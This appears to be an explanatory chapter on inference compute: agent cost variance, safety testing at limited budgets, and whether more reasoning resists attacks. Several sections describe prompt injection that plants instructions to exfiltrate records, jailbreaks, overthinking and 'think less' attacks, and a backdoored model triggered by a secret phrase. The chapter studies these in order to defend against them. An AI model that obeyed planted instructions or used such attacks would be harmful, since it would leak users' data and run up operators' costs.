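Repeated runs on the same problem vary in cost as well as in result. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many. The variation was largest on the problems that used the most tokens.

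An agent's token use is sensitive to small differences between runs because each request to the model includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose each round of work adds 2,000 tokens. An agent that finishes in 20 rounds reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens. One that takes 40 rounds reads 1,640,000, nearly four times as many for twice the rounds. Companies charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading was still the largest part of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs.

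More expensive runs did not reliably produce better results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often. Much of this repetition appears to have achieved nothing, though some may have been necessary checking.

The models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Failed problems can therefore be the most expensive. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognize when a problem is hopeless and stop.

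People's estimates of a problem's difficulty only roughly predict how many tokens an AI system will use on it. Software developers estimated how long each of a set of problems would take a professional. About 7 per cent of the problems they estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they estimated at over an hour.

A better description of the task lowers an agent's average token use but does not make it more predictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared a full specification with a plain prose description of the same problem. Agents used 29.7 per cent more tokens with the plain description, but the prompt did not change the variance. A manager who describes the payroll fault carefully can expect a smaller bill on average, but with about as much uncertainty as before.

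### Forecasting the bill

Bai and colleagues tested whether agents that choose their own effort can forecast how many tokens they will use. They let each agent inspect the files and run preliminary commands, then asked it to estimate its token use without attempting the repair. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation.

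Every model also tended to estimate too low, especially for the text it would have to read. A company that used such an estimate as a firm limit would cut off many runs before they finished. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's models had the same difficulty when they were held to their own estimates.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast how much work a task would take as they used to do it. Sonnet 4.5's forecast took about a third as many tokens as the task, and GPT-5.2's took less than 6 per cent. When a forecast uses so few tokens, even a rough one may be worth having. Bai and colleagues suggest using forecasts to identify expensive tasks and ask for the user's approval before starting them.

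*TokenCast* (2026) predicts the remaining tokens as a range and updates this forecast while the agent works, much as the monitored anytime algorithms revised their stopping times. A well-calibrated 90 per cent range contains the true figure nine times out of ten. For example, the manager might learn after ten rounds that the payroll repair will probably need another 200,000 to 900,000 tokens, and then decide whether to continue.

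A range like this would help the manager control the bill but not the agent's actions. Deleting the old payroll records takes one short command, which would hardly change the forecast.

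## What a safety test at one budget shows

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network without human help. A model that fails at the dangerous task passes the safety test, but it may have failed only because the test allowed too little computation. The argument has three premises:

1. Every test limits the computation a model can use.
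2. On many tasks, a model succeeds more often when it can use more computation.
3. After release, users may let the model use more than the test did, or the model may itself continue for longer.

Passing a safety test at one budget therefore doesn't show whether the model is safe at a larger one. How much that matters depends on how steeply success rises with the budget and how much the extra computation costs.

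### What the budget includes

The first premise is true of any test that ends. The budget includes the number of attempts as well as the limit on tokens, and the result also depends on whether the model learns that an attempt has failed. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied all three in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, at high effort settings, and let them submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved.

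A model may stop producing new answers before it reaches its token limit. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, 94 per cent of the runs on hard mathematics problems ended this way and 6 per cent used up their tokens, so a higher limit would not have changed most of them. The result partly measures how readily the model tries something new, and a developer could change that tendency with further training.

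### How success rises with tokens

The evidence for the second premise is strongest in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million.

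A low token limit affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. An agent uses some of these tokens to carry out the attack's many steps rather than to think more about each one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two reasons for using more tokens. In either case, a test that stops too early can't show whether the model would have finished.

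AISI also estimated how long a hacking task can take a person before the best models' success rate falls below 80 per cent. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. When AISI described the task set in May, its longest task took a person 12 hours. The 14-hour figure therefore probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks, so the exact number is not well supported, though the increase is.

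ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI used the lower limit to keep results comparable, and that AISI said success rates would be too high to calculate such estimates without it. A limit can therefore be suitable for ranking models but far too low to establish that a model is safe.

The gains vary widely outside computer security. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget above what published tests usually allow. HealthBench awards partial credit, so its gain is in points on its own scale.

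| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

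The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. HealthBench is a better example of a flat curve, since increasing the budget 625-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

These curves cannot fall, because a run counts as solved once the model gives a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. This scoring is appropriate for an attacker who can test each attempt, but it overstates the performance of a model that gives a patient several conflicting diagnoses. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates were lower on most of the tests.

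A curve may also be flat for only one way of using the tokens. On HealthBench, one long run beat the median score 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten separate runs, at least one run beat the median 78 per cent of the time. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget gained only 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with a single long run.

Testers can check whether success is still rising when they stop. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the growth at the limit, in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens:

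growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>2

If a model scores 40 per cent with 5 million tokens and 42 per cent with 10 million, its score is growing at 2 ÷ log₁₀(2) ≈ 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. By this measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. A budget that was large enough for one model may also be too small for its successor, because newer models generally gained more from long runs.

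### A hundred attempts at one task

Users can also spend more by trying again. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>

The chance of at least one success is 18 per cent for 10 attempts and 87 per cent for 100. A tester who made only five attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000.

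The calculation is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can recognise success. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. Someone with 100 proposed answers and no way to check them would have to pick one, and a random pick is right only 2 per cent of the time. An imperfect check helps somewhat. If it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 100 attempts give an average of 2 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones that pass. McFadyen and colleagues found that further answers to Humanity's Last Exam questions raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without it.

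Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. The same average of 2 per cent can come from very different sets of tasks:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Tasks solved in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% on one task in ten, zero on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% on one task in fifty, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

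Repeated attempts help most when the model fails through bad luck, and not at all when it lacks an ability that the task requires. Attempts can also affect one another. An administrator may block the attacker after a failed break-in, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. A model that keeps notes on its failures may do better than the formula predicts.

### Repeated attempts at unsolved mathematics

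A test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, shows both patterns. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether the attempt succeeded.

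GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the total rose to 5. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Epoch AI doesn't count the extra solutions towards Astra's score, because the budgets and the number of attempts varied.

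Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the test, give the result for each problem:

| Problem | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | None |

If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would have covered about 13 problems instead of 5. At least with these budgets, Astra could solve two of the problems every time and could not solve most of them at all. For most problems, a single attempt was therefore a good guide to whether Astra could solve them, but it was a poor one for problems 548 and 571. Astra solved each of those in one of three attempts, and each solution cost more than $300.

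In one run, an accounting error let Astra spend more than the $300 limit per attempt. Epoch AI's program charged Astra's tokens at another model's lower prices, so failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, more than the limit would have allowed. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this success from the score, which would otherwise have been 3.

They also point out that their correction is imperfect. When Astra had spent $300, its budget display showed about $140 left, and it planned its work around that figure. With an accurate display, it might have hurried and finished, or given up earlier. If a model rations its own computation, cutting off a long run after the fact is different from testing the model with a smaller budget.

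Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Failure at $300 in September did not mean that a problem would stay unsolved for long. However, the later solutions don't show what Astra could have done with more computation, because other systems and people may have contributed.

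### What developers report

AISI wrote in March that some organisations disclose the limits in their tests but that the practice is inconsistent. Definitions of dangerous capability can also omit the amount of computation allowed. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in computer security by meeting either of two conditions, and neither specifies an amount of computation. One is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human intervention. A model could meet this condition whether it needs $100 or $1 million of computation per flaw.

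Developers also have to decide which version of a product to test. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated safety tests of the ordinary reasoning model as strong proxies for the pro version, which runs more computation in parallel. It made an exception for biology, where the ordinary model was already close to the High threshold, and tested the pro version too. This is a sensible use of a limited testing budget if the ordinary model's distance from a threshold is a good guide to what the extra computation would add.

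A model's highest effort setting does not always give its highest score. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 notes that Fable 5 did best at high effort, not max, on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, writes that most of the card's coding scores are averages of five trials at max effort. An average is useful to a customer who will run the model once, but for a dangerous task, the chance of at least one success matters more.

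OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this stricter standard to attempts to talk the model into giving harmful help. At a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI plots the result against n. The test measures willingness to help rather than capability, but developers could report dangerous capabilities the same way.

Predicting results beyond the tested budget is harder. In July, AISI listed this as an open question and said it was developing methods to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. A straight extrapolation could overestimate performance, because the curve can flatten just past the tested limit, or underestimate it, because a long task may remain unsolved until the model has enough tokens to finish it.

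### Cost as a brake

The third premise is that someone may spend more, but few people can spend without limit. If each doubling of the budget brings the same gain, the cost of further success rises exponentially. In AISI's example, raising the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent takes 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Reaching 60 per cent at that rate would take another 5.6 doublings, to about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's most expensive run of up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so the larger run would cost no more than about $2,900 at the same price per token. That would deter a casual user, but not a criminal group expecting a large ransom.

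The cost of reaching a given capability also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that AI progress now brings lasting costs for each use, estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. For instance, reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. At the rates Epoch AI estimates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year and $500 to $2,000 in two.

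Much of this fall in price comes from newer models, which their developers can test separately. A model's earlier pass on a safety test becomes less reassuring only when that same model gets cheaper to run, through cheaper hardware or more efficient ways of running it. Epoch AI also warns that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI says a shortage of computing capacity could raise the price of the most capable models, at least for a time.

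Success in a test may also overstate the danger, because AISI's simulated networks lack security features that real ones have. Results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI concluded in April that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. More tokens may not be enough against a defender who notices the attack and responds.

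### Rules based on training compute

Many existing and proposed rules for advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that rapid growth in the computation spent on using models would make such rules ineffective. A developer could train a model below the threshold and reach a dangerous capability by running it for longer. Ord thought the effects on governance would depend on whether the extra computation went into public use or into training more models inside the laboratory. He softened some of his claims in a revised version that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

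The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, according to Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads*, which describes computation during use as a gap in the law. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 10<sup>19</sup> operations in a run of 50 million tokens. That is a millionth of the threshold, but one such run may solve a task that the model fails at 2 million tokens. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. An American executive order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

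Training compute is still a useful first filter if models trained with more of it gain more from extra tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models levelled off at a low score within 100 million tokens, while Mythos Preview completed most of the steps. This is weak evidence for a training-compute threshold, because newer models differ in more than the amount of training. A rule could keep the threshold to decide which developers must run tests, and require them to report each test's budget, the number of attempts and whether success was still rising when the budget ran out.

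## Whether more thinking protects against attack

The extra computation that makes a model better at hacking may also make it harder to attack. Suppose the payroll model looks up an error message and opens a web page on which someone has hidden an instruction to email the employee records to a stranger. Hiding instructions in material a model reads is called prompt injection. A model that acts immediately may follow the instruction. A model that reasons first can recognize that the instruction came from a web page rather than its user, and that it therefore shouldn't be followed.

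More thinking can help a model resist an attack only if the model knows a rule to apply. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for a safe response. The model must be able to tell instructions from other text, someone must have written a rule that covers the case, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule correctly. The paper claims only that more thinking helps with the last condition.

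### OpenAI's test of o1

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of this idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much reasoning they requested and did not train the models to resist the attacks.

In the simplest task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. In one trace, the model notices the repeated instructions to answer 42 and considers whether the user wants that answer. It then recalls that it should ignore the marked text, and correctly multiplies 66 by 53.

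| What the attacker did | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Filled the marked text with examples of the wrong answer | Success fell towards zero for any fixed number of examples |
| Planted instructions in a web page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Altered the model's internal representation of the text, which needs access to the model itself | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but a strong enough attack still worked |
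| Tried 35 known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a model's rules) | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| Had another model reword harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts | Little change; the attacker soon succeeded at every level |

The last row is the main exception. The attacking model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent from the request, which often left a request that o1 was allowed to answer. For example, o1 refused to explain how to plagiarise without getting caught, but it described how people had done so in the past. More reasoning can't settle whether to answer a request when the rules leave that open. Zaremba and colleagues argue that such answers may not break OpenAI's rules, and that human judges often disagreed about them.

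A little reasoning can also help the attacker. With almost no reasoning, the model often failed to follow the instruction to multiply by 7, so the attack failed too. The attack succeeded more often as the model became able to follow the instruction, then less often as it became able to recognise the trick.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

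| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest. But levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts, and the difference between 20 and 19 per cent is a single prompt out of 80. The attackers also succeeded at every level, so extra reasoning only delayed them.

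### Open and newer models

In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*). They used budget forcing, which cuts off or prolongs a reasoning trace, to set budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens.

| Attack | Model | Resistance at 100 tokens | Resistance at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
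| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | About 35% | About 75% |
| Tricking the model into revealing a secret | QwQ-32B | About 60% | About 80% |
| Openly harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | About 70% | About 70% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the first two improvements mainly to their own instructions, which told the models not to obey text in the data and not to reveal secrets. With more tokens, the models could recognise that these rules applied. A budget of 100 tokens also cuts a reasoning model off almost at once, so part of the gain may come from not interrupting it so early.

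The injection test was also mild. In one example, the model had to interpret a law, and the text of the law ended with a request to say what books are made of. That request is easier to ignore than one an attacker has refined over many attempts.

Even on this test, QwQ-32B obeyed a quarter of the planted instructions at the largest reasoning budget. If an attacker plants ten instructions and the model's responses are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or 94 per cent. The extra thinking could still be worth its price. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction. Raising resistance from 35 to 75 per cent then prevents a successful attack on 0.04 per cent of documents. At $10 per million tokens, the extra reasoning costs about 16 cents per document, so it saves money if a successful attack would cause more than $400 in losses.

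Refusal rates for openly harmful requests may have stayed flat because those requests need little interpretation. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that such requests are too ambiguous for more thinking to help. But one of their examples asks how to rob a bank, and a model should not need 16,000 tokens to recognize that as harmful.

More thinking appears to help when the harm is harder to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models on requests whose harmful purpose emerged only when the model put several pieces of text together. Across texts of different lengths, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0 per cent at low reasoning effort to 64.6 per cent at medium and 80.4 per cent at high. Moving from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning and still left about one response in five unsafe.

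Other results suggest that the first bit of thinking helps most. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions and measured how often this changed a model's answers. Moving GPT-5.4 from no effort to low effort made its answers much more stable, but moving from medium to high did not improve stability further on one of the two measures. No attacker wrote the irrelevant text, so this is only indirect evidence about security.

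*The Curse of Helpfulness* reports that thinking made most of the smaller Qwen3 models it tested worse at ignoring stray instructions. Wu and colleagues, however, found that more thinking usually helped models from the same family. Both results can be right, because switching thinking off is different from interrupting it after 100 tokens.

The 2025 results therefore do not show how much a higher effort setting protects a current model. A company that relies on this protection should test its own model against prompt injections at each setting, with repeated attempts.

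### Does every token add risk?

Wu and colleagues also judged the reasoning trace, counting a failure if it contained unsafe or planted content at any point, whatever the model finally answered. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to below 20 per cent at 16,000.

They explain the decline by arguing that each additional token is another chance to write something bad. If every token carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one bad token in a trace of L tokens is at least:

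1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>

With p = 0.0001, this is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000.

The first half of the argument is true by definition, because a longer trace contains the shorter one and extending it can't remove a bad token. Resistance measured this way can therefore only fall or stay level as a trace grows, so only the size of the fall is informative.

The second half depends on the size of p, the chance of a bad token at each step. A language model gives nearly every possible token some probability, so p may have a minimum above zero, but that minimum could be tiny. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one bad token in 16,000 is only 1.6 per cent. Some systems also exclude the least likely tokens before choosing one, which can reduce the risk at a given step to zero.

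A constant risk per token doesn't fit the results for R1-Qwen-14B either. A risk of 0.0001 matches the figure for 16,000 tokens but would give 99 per cent resistance at 100 tokens, not the observed 90. A 10 per cent failure rate within 100 tokens requires a risk of about 0.001, but then only about one trace in 20 million would still be clean after 16,000 tokens.

The average risk per token must therefore have been about ten times higher at the start than later. One possible reason is that the model follows some planted instructions immediately and is unlikely to follow others. The risk may also change within a trace, since a model that has written "this request comes from the web page, so I should ignore it" is probably less likely to obey afterwards. Budget forcing could undo this, because it makes the model reconsider when it was ready to answer. Traces that are long for other reasons may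 therefore be safer than the ones in this test.

A bad token also does harm only in some circumstances, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

| Content of the trace | When it does harm |
|---|---|
| A planted instruction that the model considers following | If it affects the answer or an action |
| A password or other secret | If the attacker can read the trace |
| Directions for something dangerous | If the person asking can read the trace |
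| A tool call that the system carries out | As soon as the system carries it out |

The fall from 90 to below 20 per cent for prompt injection is therefore less alarming than it looks. In the first row, the model can still change course before giving its final answer, and the same study found that final answers generally became more resistant with more thinking. In the second and third rows, hiding the trace helps, although attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal it.

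Hiding the trace doesn't prevent harmful tool calls during reasoning. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools while reasoning, then planted instructions designed to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning's resistance fell from 100 per cent with a budget of 100 tokens to about 87 per cent with 8,000. The test is only preliminary, because the models had no real tools and 100 tokens leave little room to write a call. In the payroll case, though, if the model requests a deletion 3,000 tokens into its reasoning and the system carries it out, recognising the trick at token 5,000 is too late. The system could avoid this by holding back irreversible calls until the model has finished reasoning and something other than the model has checked them.

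### Making a model think too long

An attacker can also target the decision about how long to think. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can't change the user's question or the model, but controls a web page, document or code repository that an application will read. The attacker plants text containing a laborious but harmless-looking problem, which the model solves before it answers the user. The answer is usually still right, so the user has no reason to complain, but whoever pays for the tokens gets a larger bill. On a free or flat-price service, the company running the service pays it.

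The table gives average reasoning tokens on questions about facts, each accompanied by a Wikipedia article. Accuracy changed by 5 percentage points at most.

| Model | Without the attack | With the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 times |
| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 11 times |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 times |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 times |
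| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3 times |

The largest increase Kumar and colleagues report is 46 times, for o1 on a different set of questions. The attack added about 7,000 tokens per question on both sets, and the ratio is higher on the second only because o1 normally used fewer tokens there (160 per question). For GPT-5, the attack in the table added about 3,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that is 3 cents per question, or about $30,000 for a million questions. A poisoned page could therefore become expensive only if many users' questions led to it.

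Newer models are also vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7, though it may also think more when it isn't under attack. Kumar and colleagues tested coding agents by planting problems in the files they read. The most effective version of this attack multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6. Claude Code's output also grew from about 2,500 to 10,500 tokens, so the reasoning figure understates the effect on it. All three agents still passed every test of their finished programs.

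A lower effort setting reduces the damage but does not prevent it. With o1 at low effort, the attack raised the number of reasoning tokens from 350 to 4,940, which is six times what the model used at high effort without an attack.

In some later attacks, the attacker submits the question directly. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find illogical versions of mathematics problems that kept models reasoning. On competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 355 tokens to 8,817, and o3's from 416 to 1,618. The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares DeepSeek-R1's longest responses rather than its averages. Questions developed on a small open model also lengthened the responses of larger models, so an attacker can prepare them cheaply. However, an attacker who pays by the token also pays for the extra reasoning, so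 this attack mainly threatens free and flat-price services.

A more extreme attack needs a tampered model. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered four open models so that a secret phrase made them reason until they reached their token limit. The models otherwise behaved almost normally. The attack failed when the researchers tried to convert it into ordinary text for an unaltered model. It therefore threatens companies that download models from untrusted sources, rather than every service that accepts questions.

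Slowdown attacks may also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. At all but the lowest reasoning level, Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of runs with the most reasoning than in typical runs. They suspect the model was stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker might exploit this by giving the model a puzzle that uses up its thinking before it considers whether a request is safe. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign of an attack as well as of inconsistent errors.

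### Defences against slowdown

Kumar and colleagues first tried three commercial or open prompt-injection filters. None flagged the attack, which contains no harmful request. They then had a language model remove irrelevant text or paraphrase everything. They tested both a general attack that fits any document and one tailored to a particular document.

| Defence | Reasoning under the general attack | Reasoning under the tailored attack |
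|---|---|---|
| Injection filters | No improvement | Not reported |
| Removing irrelevant text | 6 times normal | 0.8 times normal |
| Rewriting the text | 0.5 times normal | 1.5 times normal |

Kumar and colleagues call the existing defences largely ineffective, but rewriting removed most of the slowdown in this test. Rewriting may also have made the answers worse, since accuracy was 40 to 50 per cent afterwards, compared with 60 per cent without an attack or a defence. But the accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the undefended model scored an implausible 100 per cent under attack.

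A program could also monitor the trace for reasoning unrelated to the user's question. Several thousand tokens about a puzzle would stand out in a payroll repair. Kumar and colleagues suggested such a monitor but did not test it, and they noted that models under pressure may write traces that are harder to interpret.

A firm token limit is the simplest protection. In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, their attack raised the average response from 921 tokens to 4,000, the most the limit allowed. But an attacker can still disrupt the service if the model reaches the limit without returning an answer, so budget forcing would be useful here too.

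### Making a model think too little

An attacker can also persuade a model to skip the reasoning that would have protected it, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "Think Less" attack. They took an attack that already worked when the models thought only briefly and added text that discouraged reasoning. This substantially reduced o1-mini's reasoning and made the attack more successful. It was less effective against o1-preview, though they caution that different wording might have worked on that model too.

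They also checked whether their other attacks had worked because they shortened the models' reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed, and in some it increased. Vulnerability to having reasoning cut short is therefore a separate weakness, and an operator can watch for such attacks by flagging runs with unusually little reasoning.

Such a monitor needs to know how much reasoning is normal for the task. A question about the date of the next payday may need no reasoning, but a deletion with no reasoning before it should raise an alarm. A quick decision may also be an ordinary mistake, since a model trained to save tokens can skip a check without an attacker's influence.

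### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

These experiments show that planted text can lengthen or shorten a model's thinking. Such text could plausibly also affect the controls that products use to set effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes several of these controls. Some models read a keyword in their instructions, whereas Qwen3 enforces a token budget by interrupting the reasoning. A web page might contain text that imitates the keyword, but that text can't change how tokens are counted.

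This claim about keywords is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues and Zaremba and colleagues changed how long models thought without changing the setting itself. Kumar and colleagues do warn, citing the 2025 paper *Rerouting LLM Routers*, that an attacker could manipulate a system into choosing a more expensive effort level.

One proposal is to estimate the necessary effort from trusted text alone, such as the user's question. This would stop a web page from influencing the estimate, but it would also discard useful information. For example, a user may describe a payroll fault in one line, when only the error log and program files show how hard it is to fix.

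A compromise would be to set a minimum and a maximum amount of computation based on the user's question and the permitted actions, and let the model choose within that range as it reads. A program outside the model would enforce both limits. The maximum would limit the bill from a slowdown attack. The minimum should be a required check, such as testing a deletion on a copy first, rather than a number of tokens, because the model could use any number of tokens on a planted puzzle. The model would then have to run the test even if it had read in a document that the test was unnecessary.

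## What people can limit and what they can read

A company can limit a model's computation with a hard cap, guidance or an external stop. A hard cap is a numerical limit the model can't exceed, because a program outside the model enforces it. Guidance is an instruction the model interprets, so the outcome depends partly on the model's judgement. An external stop ends a run whether or not the model has finished.

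### Caps, guidance and stops

Developers who use Claude can set a cap, max_tokens, on how much it writes, and an effort level, which is only guidance. The cap covers everything Claude writes in response to one request, including its thinking, and Anthropic states that Claude never generates past it.

The cap applies to each request, not to the whole task. Whenever Claude calls a tool, the result comes back in a new request with its own cap. If the payroll repair takes 40 requests, each capped at 16,000 tokens, Claude can write up to 640,000 tokens. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so the output could cost up to 80 cents per request and $32 for the whole repair.

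The bill also includes the text Claude rereads at each request. If every request uses its full 16,000 tokens, rereading adds about $125 at Fable 5's normal input price, or about $20 if the company caches the earlier text. To limit the whole repair, the company has to add up the tokens from all the requests and stop sending them once the total reaches its limit.

Even a control that looks exact can have this gap. Claude could exceed Anthropic's older thinking budget when it thought between tool calls. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the limit was the entire context window, the 200,000 tokens of text Claude could consider at once.

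An external stop has to act on something the model doesn't control. An administrator who types "stop" into the conversation is only giving guidance, because the model still has to read the message and comply. If she revokes the agent's database password instead, the agent can't make any more changes through that account, although it may leave a table half-moved.

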